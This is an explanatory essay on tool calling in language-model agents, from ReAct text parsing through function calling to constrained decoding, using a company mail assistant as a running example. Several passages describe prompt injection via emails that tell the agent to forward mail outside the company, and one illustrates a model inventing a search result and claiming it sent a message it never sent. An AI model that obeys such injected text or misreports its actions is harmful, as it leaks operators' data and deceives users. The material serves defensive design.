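# From parsed text actions to trained-in function calling: what operators of language-model agents can still control

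## What a tool call is and where an operator can intervene

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model's output leads to actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a language model "cannot act; it can only produce text". An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, reads that text and carries out some of the actions it describes. The scaffold holds the passwords, the network addresses and the code that performs these actions.

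Such a system involves three parties. The provider trains the model or serves it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The operator, a person or company, builds or deploys an agent on top of the model. The end user gives the agent its tasks. Between 2022 and 2026, the way models write actions changed several times, and each change altered what the operator could control.

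### From tokens to a call

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Sampling picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats. Unless something restricts the choice, any token can come next, including one that makes the output invalid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a misplaced curly brace.

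A tool call is model output that names a tool and gives its arguments. Most calls today use JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields inside curly braces. A call to send a message might look like this:

```json
{"name": "send_mail",
 "input": {"to": "dana@corp.example", "body": "The March budget is 48,000 euros."}}
```

This is still only text. It has no effect until a program executes it.

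Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, a benchmark of poorly documented tools, set this out formally. A tool has four parts: a name *n*, documentation *d*, a description of its parameters *p*, and the executable function *e*. Given a user's query *q*, the model samples its output *s* from

P(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ)).

If *s* contains a call to tool *i*, the system computes the result *r* = *e*ᵢ(arguments) and adds it to the text, and the model continues generating with both the call and the result in its input. The functions *e* do not appear in the formula. The model's input includes a description of `send_mail` but not its code, so the operator can put any check inside that code without changing the model's input.

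### One turn of the loop

For example, a company runs a mail assistant for its staff. The assistant has three tools: `search_mail` finds messages that match a query, `read_mail` returns the text of one message, and `send_mail` sends a text to an address. The company is the operator, and it wants no message sent outside the company. Staff addresses end in @corp.example. An employee types, "Tell Dana the final March budget."

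The scaffold sends the API a request containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's sentence and the descriptions of the three tools. The provider turns all of this into one sequence of tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the API inserts the tool descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, and OpenAI bills them as input.

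The model then generates a reply, which here is probably a call to `search_mail` with the query "March budget" rather than prose. The API passes the call to the scaffold as data. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its fields as an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. The scaffold has not yet run the search.

Next, the call goes to the dispatcher, the part of the scaffold that determines whether to execute calls. The dispatcher matches the name in the call to a function and runs it with the company's mail credentials. The scaffold labels the result with the call's identifier, appends it to the conversation and sends the model the instructions, tool descriptions, question, call and result. In the basic arrangement, the model keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to send the whole history each time.

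The second reply might be a call to `read_mail`, the third a call to `send_mail`, and the fourth a sentence telling the employee that Dana has the figure. One instruction has then led to four requests and three executions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle as a loop that continues as long as the model's responses end in a tool call. A single response may also contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes this. A dispatcher that inspects only the first call in a response would let the others through unchecked.

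The model can break the company's rule in this task in at least two ways. If the mailbox contains two people called Dana, one in the finance department and one at an outside auditing firm, the model may fill in the auditor's address. `read_mail` also puts text by strangers into the same token sequence as the operator's instructions, so a message that says "forward this thread to the address below" can make the model more likely to forward mail to an outside address. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced function calling, warned that untrusted data in a tool's output can lead a model to take unintended actions.

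All three mail tools run in the operator's own program, but Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and a few other tools on its own servers. For those tools, the operator's program usually receives notice of a call only after it has finished. If the company added web retrieval to the mail assistant, a retrieval could send the contents of a message outside the company without any call to `send_mail`, because a web address can contain text. It would normally be too late for the dispatcher to block it, so the operator would depend on the provider's settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that since 20 October 2026 an organisation's administrators can turn web retrieval off or restrict it to chosen domains.

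### Five powers of the operator

An operator can decide which actions exist, fix the form of a tool call, force or forbid a call, read and edit the text that leads to it, and stop it before it runs. Some of these powers are much stronger than others, as the mail assistant shows.

An operator can intervene before the model runs by choosing which actions to make available. If the company leaves out `send_mail` and gives the assistant no other way to get data out, no prompt or malicious message can make it send mail, but employees must then send their own. A more precise method is to restrict what the tool accepts. OpenAI recommends designing parameters so that invalid requests cannot be written, and using code to fill in known values. If `send_mail` took a staff number instead of an address, and the scaffold looked up the address in the staff directory, the model could not specify an outside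 recipient. However, `send_mail` here takes a plain address and a body, as does the example function in OpenAI's 2023 announcement.

Fixing the form of a call means ensuring that it has the right fields with the right types of value. The operator specifies these in a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments. When the schema is enforced, the scaffold can rely on finding a `to` field that contains a string. That prevents crashes and misreadings, but it does little to ensure that the call follows the company's rule, since the auditor's address is also a string. OpenAI notes that a model can still put wrong values in a correctly formed object.

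APIs have also let operators force or forbid calls, usually through a setting named `tool_choice`. OpenAI's default lets the model make any number of calls or none. Other values require at least one call, require a particular function, restrict calls to a subset of the tools, or forbid calls entirely. The company might force `search_mail` on the first turn so that an answer about the budget is based on actual mail. It might then allow only searching and reading until the employee has confirmed the recipient. A tool restricted this way still has its description in the prompt, unlike a tool that has been removed.

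Operators can intervene in more ways in the text before a call, but with less certain results. An operator can write "never send mail outside the company" in the system prompt, cut a suspicious message out of the history before the next request, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it is about to go wrong. Some APIs also allowed prefill, in which the operator writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for directing the model's actions and enforcing formats such as JSON. All of these methods work by changing probabilities. The system prompt instruction, for example, makes a call to an outside address less likely but doesn't rule it out.

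An operator can add checks to the dispatcher. Before it runs `send_mail`, a few lines of code can check that the address ends in @corp.example and return an error if it doesn't. This works the same way whether the bad address came from a confusion between two Danas or from an attacker's message, and it needs no help from the provider. The code can also ask a person to approve the call. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email. But the dispatcher's own checks catch only the errors the operator thought to test for, so a message to the right Dana with the wrong budget would pass the address check.

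### The stages from 2022 to 2026

The main changes came in this order:

- **2022:** ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions in plain text.
- **13 June 2023:** function calling in OpenAI's API.
- **6 August 2024:** strict mode, also from OpenAI.
- **25 November 2024:** the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to agents, which Anthropic published in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).
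- **2025 and 2026:** native formats, meaning layouts for tool calls on which providers train their models, and new limits on what APIs accept. The vendor blog Digital Applied dates the end of prefill on Claude Opus 4.6 to that model's release on 5 February 2026. Forced calls ended on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *Release notes* date to 1 September 2026. On 9 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 arrived with a check against edits to earlier turns.

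OpenAI had already fine-tuned its June 2023 models to detect when a function was needed and to write JSON that matched the function's signature, so training for tool calls is older than its place in this list suggests.

### Control lost to training and control lost to policy

An operator can lose control over a behaviour when it moves into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The API still accepts the old kind of request, but the model handles it less well than the kind it was trained on. An operator can also lose control when the provider removes an option from the API. Requests that use the option then fail, even if the model could have handled them.

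Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, a 2024 page about an older format in which operators described their tools inside the prompt, shows an early case of loss through training. Operators could still use the format, but Anthropic warned that it was not optimised for the Claude 3 models and might perform worse. Training now also favours particular designs for individual tools. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for running shell commands, editing files and other common jobs, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those schemas. A custom tool for the same job still works, but Anthropic's page on these schemas says that Claude calls it less reliably and recovers from errors less gracefully. Neither page gives figures, and a provider has an interest in moving operators to its own formats, so operators have to measure the drop in performance themselves.

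The clearest example of operators losing control through policy is the limit on editing a conversation's history. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the scaffold sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people were altering the conversation before such a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, which they then used to train other models. The API now checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since the block was produced, and by default returns an error if they have. An operator who removes a suspicious email from the history can trigger the same error as someone trying to copy the model. On Claude Fable 5.1, the rule applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Older and newer accounts use the same model, so training cannot explain the difference. On Claude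 Fable 5.2, the rule applies to every account.

It is harder to tell whether the limit on forced calls comes from training or from the API. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many providers, explains that forcing a call on a model whose thinking is always on makes it skip the thinking and fit its working into the tool's arguments. This behavior is a fairly good reason not to force calls, but the refusal to accept them is an API rule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows that the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts forced calls even though its thinking is also always on. OpenAI's guide, in a version that already covers GPT-6 Astra, still lists the settings that force a call. It seems that training created the problem and Anthropic chose to protect operators from it by removing the option.

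The two kinds of loss require different responses. When a provider closes an option, the operator gets an error message, and the provider can reopen the option without retraining the model. A loss through training produces no error. The mail assistant keeps running after a change of model, perhaps with a few more calls to the wrong tool, and the company finds out only if it tests for that. If the operator switches to an open-weights model, which it can download and run on its own machines, the provider's API rules no longer apply. The operator can again edit any turn and write the start of any reply, but the model still has whatever habits its training gave it.

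## Reading actions out of free text

Before function calling, an API returned the model's output as plain text, and the operator had to find the action in it. Operators usually prompted the model to write tool calls in a fixed layout, and wrote a parser to extract the tool's name and arguments. A tool call in such a layout is a text action.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known layout in *ReAct*. The paper starts with an agent that receives an observation *o*ₜ at each step *t* and chooses an action *a*ₜ from a set *A*, based on the context *c*ₜ of all observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. It joins the context, *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), and so changes the probabilities of later actions, but it has no effect on the outside world and produces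 no observation.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) rather than training the model, Google's PaLM-540B, and the model continued in the same layout. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, they wrote six examples by hand, each a series of Thought, Action and Observation lines. The model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer, and it wrote these actions in forms such as `search[entity]`.

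"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" also tests ReAct on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. It measures what the thoughts contribute by deleting them from the examples and running the same model with actions alone.

| Benchmark | Measure | Actions only | ReAct | Trained system |
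|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | exact answers (%) | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | accuracy (%) | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld | success, best prompt (%) | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | success (%) | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

The thoughts helped a great deal in the game and the shop. On the two Wikipedia tests they raised scores by about two points, and specially trained systems still scored far higher. Reasoning without actions scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, slightly better than ReAct. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a frequent one in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

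In 2022 experiments with the smaller PaLM models, prompting for the ReAct layout gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four methods compared. Fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct runs improved the 8-billion-parameter model so much that it beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter model.

The reason for ReAct's success is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to the alternation of reasoning and action. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results. In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues made six prompts for each type of ALFWorld task by choosing and ordering two of three example runs, and success ranged from 48% to 71% depending on the prompt.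 An operator who wrote the examples therefore had a lot of influence over the agent, though it must have been hard to predict which examples would work.

ReAct also let people redirect an agent in the middle of a task. In one ALFWorld game, the model wrote a false thought at step 17 and went on to fail. When a person deleted the false sentence, added hints to a thought at step 23, and let the model continue from the edited text, it completed the task. Yao and colleagues point out that the person edited two thoughts instead of typing tens of actions, and that changing a few actions in a run without thoughts might not have altered what came next. They showed one example and left systematic study for later, so it is unclear how often such edits succeed. The method needs only an API from the provider that accepts any text. The transcript was a string in the operator's own program, and the model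 continued from an edited thought just as it would from one it had generated.

### From the prompt to the tool

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, turned the ReAct layout into reusable code. Its scaffold fills a prompt template with the tools' names and descriptions. The template asks the model to write a Thought, then an Action that names one tool, then an Action Input. An Observation line for the tool's result follows. These lines can repeat any number of times before a Final Answer. The template ends with "Thought:", so the model's output begins partway through a line.

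A model that has learned this layout will tend to continue past the Action Input and write the Observation too, because that is the most likely next line. It would then be making up the result of a search that no program has run. To prevent this, the scaffold sends a stop sequence with the request, which is a string that tells the API where to end generation. LangChain uses a line break followed by "Observation".

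Suppose the mail assistant from the earlier example runs on this code. The employee asks it to tell Dana the final March budget, and the model writes:

```
I need the final March figure before I write to Dana.
Action: search_mail
Action Input: March budget
```

The parser applies a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text. LangChain publishes this one:

```
Action\s*\d*\s*:[\s]*(.*?)[\s]*Action\s*\d*\s*Input\s*\d*\s*:[\s]*(.*)
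```

The pattern finds the word "Action", an optional number, and a colon. It takes the text from that colon to "Action Input" as the tool's name, and everything after the next colon as the argument. Here it extracts `search_mail` and `March budget`.

The scaffold then looks up the tool's name. If the model has named a tool that doesn't exist, LangChain runs a stand-in tool that only returns a message saying the name is invalid and the model should try another. `search_mail` does exist, so the scaffold runs it with the string `March budget`. To build the next prompt, LangChain appends the model's text, the search result after "Observation:", and a new "Thought:". The loop ends when the model writes a Final Answer or reaches a step or time limit.

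This parser returns one string per call, but `send_mail` needs an address and a body. The company would have to define a format that combines both in one string, explain it in the prompt and write more code to split them.

### Outputs that the parser rejects

The model might write this instead:

```
I should look for the March budget in the mailbox.
search_mail: March budget
```

A person would understand the model's output without the word "Action", but the pattern doesn't match it. LangChain's code then raises the error "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:'" and runs nothing. It raises a similar error when an Action line has no Action Input after it.

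A worse output contains an action and a final answer together:

```
I need the final March figure.
Action: search_mail
Action Input: March budget
Observation: The final March budget is 52,000 euros.
Thought: I can write to Dana now.
Final Answer: I have told Dana that the budget is 52,000 euros.
```

The model invented the search result and reported a message it never sent. A working stop sequence would have cut this output off before the Observation line. But some models don't support stop sequences, and a model can also go directly from an action to an answer without writing an Observation line.

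Until June 2023, when an output contained both an action and a final answer, the parser returned the answer and ignored the action. The employee would have read that Dana had the figure, although the scaffold had neither searched the mailbox nor sent anything. *Raise an exception in MKRL and Chat Output Parsers if parsing text* (Azrak, 2023) changed the code to raise an error instead. (MRKL, misspelt in the title, was one of LangChain's text-parsing agents.) Azrak was not sure that the old behaviour was a mistake, because the project's test data included such outputs, and asked the project lead whether it had been deliberate.

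The new check searches for "Final Answer:" anywhere in the output, so the parser also rejects a correct call to `send_mail` if the body contains that phrase.

### Outputs that the parser misreads

An error at least shows the operator that something went wrong. In other cases the parser returned a result, and the result was wrong.

Multi-line arguments caused one such failure. In regular expressions, a dot normally matches any character except a line break, and LangChain's older parser for conversational agents kept that default. If the model wrote a three-paragraph argument, the parser returned only the first line. In the mail assistant, Dana might receive "Hi Dana," without the budget. The log would show a successful call, and the operator would learn of the problem when the recipient asked about the message. *Update regex in output parser*, by Sharma and Chase, fixed this by letting the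 pattern match across line breaks.

The same conversational parser treated any output containing "AI:" as a reply to the user and returned whatever came after the last occurrence. If an employee asked for messages with the subject "AI: draft policy", the model's search request would contain "AI:", so the search would not run and the employee would get "draft policy" as the answer.

Quotation marks also caused trouble. Models often put quotes around a search term, so the parser removed them from either end of an argument. This damaged SQL database queries that ended with a quoted column name. LangChain's *MRKL output parser no longer breaks well formed queries* made an exception for arguments that start with "SELECT", though its description says there may be a cleaner option. LangChain's published ReAct parser has no such exception. If the mail assistant searched for `from:dana "March budget"`,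 this parser would remove the closing quotation mark.

Patterns that match across line breaks can capture too much text. Suppose the stop sequence is turned off, and after a call to `send_mail` the model invents an Observation confirming delivery and begins another action. The text contains no final answer, so the parser raises no error. It takes everything after the first "Action Input:" as the argument, so Dana receives the budget followed by the invented confirmation and the model's next thought.

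Some scaffolds asked for JSON inside a block marked off by backticks. This made calls with several arguments easier to write, but the parser still had to infer what the model intended. When LangChain's parser for this layout found no such block, it treated the whole output as the final answer, so a call with missing backticks would reach the user as a reply. When it found a list of actions, it kept only the first. According to a comment in the code, OpenAI's "gpt turbo" model often ignored the instruction to write a single action.

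### Error messages and looser patterns

By default, a failed parse ended the run with an error. *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent* (Deepak S V, 2023) added a way to recover, because models, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo, often left out a required line. The scaffold puts the parser's error message where a tool result would normally go and asks the model to continue. In the example with the missing Action line, the next prompt would contain the model's faulty text and an Observation about the missing "Action:", and the model would probably write the call correctly on the second attempt. LangChain's *handle_parsing_errors* also lets operators supply a fixed message or a function that builds one from the error.

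Each retry requires another request, and the model may not improve. In a log from *Fixing blank thoughts in verbose for "_Exception" Action* (Deepak S V, 2023), a model reported that a table contains 38,175 accounts. The parser rejected the format, and the scaffold returned an error. The model then gave the same answer in slightly different words but the same format, and received the same error. The message did not specify what was wrong with the format, so it gave the model little help.

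Developers also loosened the pattern so that more outputs would pass. One fix allowed a space or a line break after "Action Input:". LangChain's *Changed regex to cover new line before action serious* then addressed outputs that looked valid but raised an error. It replaced a pattern that required a line break directly before "Action Input" with one that allows any amount of white space there, or none.

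A looser pattern rejects fewer good calls but accepts more text that was never meant as a call. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the budget, and the model writes this thought on a single line: "The email wants Action: send_mail Action Input: eve@other.example, which I must refuse." The older pattern would find no call, but the newer one extracts `send_mail` as the tool and the rest of the sentence as its argument. Unless the code behind `send_mail` rejects that string, the scaffold tries to send a message the model had declined to send.

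### What the operator owned

When actions were written as text, the operator controlled nearly everything except the model's weights. It could change the examples, rename the Action line, write a different parser for each model, and edit or delete any part of the transcript before the next request. Early on, LangChain included code that could add "Action:" to the end of an output with no action in it, a form of prefill that needed no special feature from the provider. The operator could also keep the same layout when switching providers, if the new model followed it.

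Every call had to pass through the parser, which gave the operator a place to control calls, but the parser was a weak filter. Like a schema, it tested only the form of a call, so a message to the outside auditor parsed just as well as one to the right Dana. The parser would stop the message to the auditor only for a formatting error, such as a missing colon, and the error message would then prompt the model to write the same call again with the error fixed.

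Real protection had to come from the set of tools or from checks at execution. Yao and colleagues relied on the set of tools in 2022. Their agents could not edit Wikipedia or buy a real product because no available action did either. Supermodel Tools reprints the LangChain function that carries out each step of the loop, including a comment that developers can override it to control how the agent acts. An operator could check the recipient's address at that point, but would have to write the code for it.

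LangChain no longer recommends this approach. Its source code documentation describes the text-parsing ReAct agent as older and not well suited to production, and its *OUTPUT_PARSING_FAILURE* page advises developers to use tool calling without a parser where they can.

### Why some operators still choose text

One argument for text is that a strict format may distract the model from choosing the right tool. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tests a layout with no JSON. The model first writes out its thinking, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A parser runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step, which may use another model, produces the reply. For the mail assistant's first turn, the list would mark `search_mail` YES and both `read_mail` and `send_mail` NO.

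They compared this with the function calling built into ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The tests covered two scenarios, customer service for a music venue with seven tools and mental health support with eight, and each had 16 invented user messages. Two wordings of the prompts and five repetitions brought the total to 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

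Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with the YES/NO list. Every model improved, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 went from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 from about 40% to 90%. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout account for almost half of the average gain, which would be about 12 points without them. DeepSeek R1, which had no native function calling, reached 94.1% with the list. Total token use fell by 31%, mostly because the prompts no longer contained JSON tool definitions, although the outputs grew longer.

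It is unclear how much of this gain comes from avoiding JSON. The YES/NO layout also separates the choice of tools from the reply, makes the model consider every tool, and has it reason in writing first. An operator could keep all three features and still request the final list in JSON, but Johnson and colleagues did not test that combination. More importantly, none of their tools took an argument and every trial was a single turn, so the results cover whether a model picks `send_mail` at the right moment but not whether it fills in the right address. The method also adds delay because it needs a second step after tool selection, even when no tool is necessary. Johnson and colleagues expect the advantage to need regular retesting as providers train models more on structured calls.

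Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, compared text and structured calls on longer tasks with real arguments. An agent explored software repositories with shell commands and then classified items in them, for example by judging whether a changed line of code helped to fix a bug. In the text version, the model wrote each command between opening and closing tags. The closing tag was the stop sequence, and simple string operations extracted the command. The structured version used Amazon Bedrock's tool calling. Both versions ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 648 items from four earlier studies.

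| | Structured calls | Text with stop sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | $0.085 | $0.067 |
| Time per item | 29.3 s | 25.4 s |
| Output tokens per item | about 1,100 | 720 |
| Tool errors | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy: bug-fix lines | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy: security reviews | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| Accuracy: type of maintenance | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy: real projects or not | 87.8% | 84.3% |

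Text commands cost about a fifth less than structured calls. Structured calls were more accurate on three of the tasks and text on the fourth, but the uncertainty ranges overlap on all four, so neither method is clearly more accurate. Härtel thinks text used fewer tokens because generation stops as soon as the command is complete. The two versions also cached repeated prompts differently, which may explain some of the cost difference.

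These conditions suited a text action. The agent's only tool was the shell, which took a single string as its argument, and a misread command could do little damage because the agent worked in an isolated container without internet access. Härtel saw two further advantages in text, which works with any API and leaves the whole interaction visible. However, in trial runs in January 2026, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model, used the tags reliably, and Härtel excluded the other models from the text version. An operator who prefers text actions can keep the same parser when changing models, but has to test whether the new model still writes actions in the format the parser can read.

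## Requesting a structured call and forcing it to fit a schema

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released function calling, which removed the need for most of the code that parsed text actions. The operator sends machine-readable descriptions of its functions with the conversation, and the API returns either ordinary text or the name of a function with its arguments. The first version did not guarantee that the arguments would be valid. In August 2024, OpenAI added strict mode, which makes the arguments match the operator's description by preventing the model from generating any token that would violate that description.

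### The 2023 interface

The operator describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields of a JSON object and the type of value each field takes. For the mail assistant, the description of `send_mail` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send a text to an email address.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
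      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The scaffold puts this description in a list called `functions` and sends it with the system prompt and the employee's request. Suppose the assistant has already found the March figure. The model can now answer in prose or call the function. If it calls the function, the API's response contains this:

```json
{
  "function_call": {
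    "name": "send_mail",
    "arguments": "{\"to\": \"dana@corp.example\", \"body\": \"The March budget is 48,000 euros.\"}"
  }
}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string that contains JSON, so the scaffold still has to parse it. But JSON marks where the address ends and the body begins, so the scaffold no longer has to guess. A body with three paragraphs, or one that contains the words "Final Answer:", should arrive whole. Both had caused errors in LangChain's text parsers.

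OpenAI fine-tuned two models for this, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. It suggested using them to answer questions with outside tools, turn plain-language requests into database queries, and extract data from text. To extract data, a developer could define a function called `extract_people_data` that takes a list of names, birthdays and places. The arguments are the result the developer wants, so there may be no function to run.

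In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the day of the release, Willison (2023) called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern, and both used the same loop.

### What moved to the provider and what stayed

With function calling, the operator still writes the tools' names and descriptions, but the provider formats them in the prompt and separates the model's call from any surrounding prose.

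Part of the decision about when to call a function also moved from the operator's prompt into the model's training. A ReAct model chose its own actions, but it learned when to act from the operator's examples. OpenAI trained its 2023 models to decide when to call a function, so operators could leave the examples out. They could still influence the decision through the system prompt and the function descriptions.

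A decision that depends on training can change when the provider changes the model. On 27 June 2023, two weeks after the release, OpenAI automatically moved applications that used general names such as `gpt-4` to the new versions. An operator could avoid this by requesting a dated version, which OpenAI promised not to alter. OpenAI acknowledged that a new version might do worse on some tasks even if most of its scores improved. It had planned to withdraw the older versions in September 2023, but after developers complained, it kept them until at least June 2024. Requesting a dated version therefore gave an operator time to test the next one, but only until OpenAI withdrew the old one.

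The operator continued to execute the calls, as OpenAI's developer guide still specifies, so any checks in the dispatcher worked as before. These checks also became easier to write because the address now arrived in its own field.

In 2023, OpenAI recommended asking users for confirmation before consequential actions and taking in information only from trusted tools. A mail assistant can hardly follow the second recommendation, because its purpose is to read messages, and anyone who knows an employee's address can send one. Nearly all the protection it gets from OpenAI's advice therefore has to come from the confirmation step.

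### JSON mode

The 2023 models usually wrote valid calls, but nothing forced them to. *Don't trust the output for functions*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed to a comment in OpenAI's JavaScript library warning that the model might write invalid JSON or invent parameters missing from the schema. The comment told developers to validate the arguments before calling the function. So an operator who had dropped a text parser still needed a validator, and code to ask the model again when validation failed.

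OpenAI took a partial step on 6 November 2023 with JSON mode, one of the features in OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). On the same day, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company replaced the `functions` setting with a more general one called `tools`. JSON mode ensures that the output parses as JSON, apart from a few edge cases such as a reply that runs out of tokens. It does not ensure that the output has the right fields. This object is valid JSON, for example, but of no use to `send_mail`:

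```json
{"recipient": "Dana", "amount": 48000, "urgent": true}
```

In notes on a 2024 OpenAI presentation, Willison recorded the company's own view that JSON mode fell short because a model could still invent parameters or write a value of the wrong type.

JSON mode also requires the developer to tell the model in the prompt to write JSON. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that without this instruction, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches its token limit. This can happen because JSON permits any amount of whitespace between its parts. The API now returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the input. According to OpenAI's help pages, the API automatically applies JSON constraints to function-call arguments on compatible models.

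### Strict mode and its benchmark

OpenAI released strict mode on 6 August 2024. An operator turns it on by adding `"strict": true` to a tool's definition. To build strict mode, OpenAI trained a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to understand complicated schemas better, and changed how the API samples tokens so that the output could not depart from the schema.

OpenAI published three results from its own benchmark of complex schemas:

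| Model and method | Outputs that match the schema |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | under 40% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, training alone | 93% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, training and constrained decoding | 100% |

The models that scored under 40% and 93% were released more than a year apart, so some of the rise probably comes from general improvement rather than from training on schemas. The announcement doesn't include the test schemas or the number of them.

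An operator that makes many calls would still have had trouble if 93% of them matched their schema. If each of the mail assistant's three calls had an independent 7% chance of breaking its schema, about one task in five would contain at least one broken call. The mail tools have much simpler schemas than OpenAI's benchmark, so their failure rate would have been lower, but every operator would still have needed code for validation and retries.

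The last seven points came from constrained decoding, which prevents the sampler from selecting a token that breaks the schema. The score of 100% therefore follows almost directly from the method, and it measures only whether the output fits the schema.

### How constrained decoding works

Before generation starts, the API converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. In 2024 this usually took less than 10 seconds for a new schema and up to a minute for a complex one. OpenAI stored the grammar, so later requests with the same schema did not have this delay.

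The API then repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The grammar engine works out which tokens could come next without making the output invalid.
3. The sampler sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
4. The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the second step. Given the text so far, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, and a vocabulary of *n* tokens, the engine checks, for each token *t*ⱼ, whether *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ is still a valid beginning. It returns a list of *n* ones and zeros, with a zero for each token that fails.

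If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) for *t* in *A*, and *p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *A*.

Suppose the mail assistant has a tool with a field called `action`, and the schema allows only "read" and "archive". For simplicity, treat each word as a single token. The model gives these probabilities:

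| Token | Before the mask | Allowed | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| read | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67 |
| archive | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33 |

The mask prevents the sampler from selecting "delete", however high its original probability, and leaves "read" twice as likely as "archive", as it was before. The finished call looks like any other call to read a message, so the operator can't tell from it that the model had put 70% on deletion. A text parser that rejected "delete" would have raised an error and logged it. The mask avoids a retry, but the operator gets no such warning.

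The set of allowed tokens changes as the model writes. At the start of an object, the model may write an opening brace, or a brace and a quotation mark if its vocabulary has a single token for the pair. Halfway through a field name, another opening brace would be invalid. The engine therefore has to recompute the mask after every token, and quickly, because the model cannot select the next token until the mask is ready. OpenAI prepares the grammar in advance mainly to speed up this step.

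The constraint can apply to only part of a response. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, the manual of an open-source engine for constrained decoding, shows how to let a model write free text until it produces the marker that opens a function call, and apply a strict grammar from there on. The grammar controls the form of the call, but whether a call begins still depends on the model's probabilities, unless the operator uses a separate setting to force or forbid one.

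Maninger and colleagues tested a version of the method on code that calls web services. They turned the services' published specifications into constraints and applied them to 395 tasks with Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models no longer produced any addresses, request methods or arguments that the specifications forbid. The share of fully correct calls roughly tripled when the model wrote the whole call, and rose to almost two and a half times its previous level when the code already contained the right address. Many of the models' earlier mistakes were evidently errors of form, which a mask can prevent.

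### Why nested arguments need a grammar

For simple schemas, constrained decoding can use a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each character. Its current state is its only memory. Regular expressions usually run on such machines. A finite-state machine can handle `send_mail`, whose arguments are two strings in one object.

Now suppose the company wants employees to be able to combine search conditions, such as "from Dana, and about either the budget or the forecast". The schema for `search_mail` could define a filter in terms of itself:

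```
filter → condition
filter → {"all": [filter, filter]}
filter → {"any": [filter, filter]}
```

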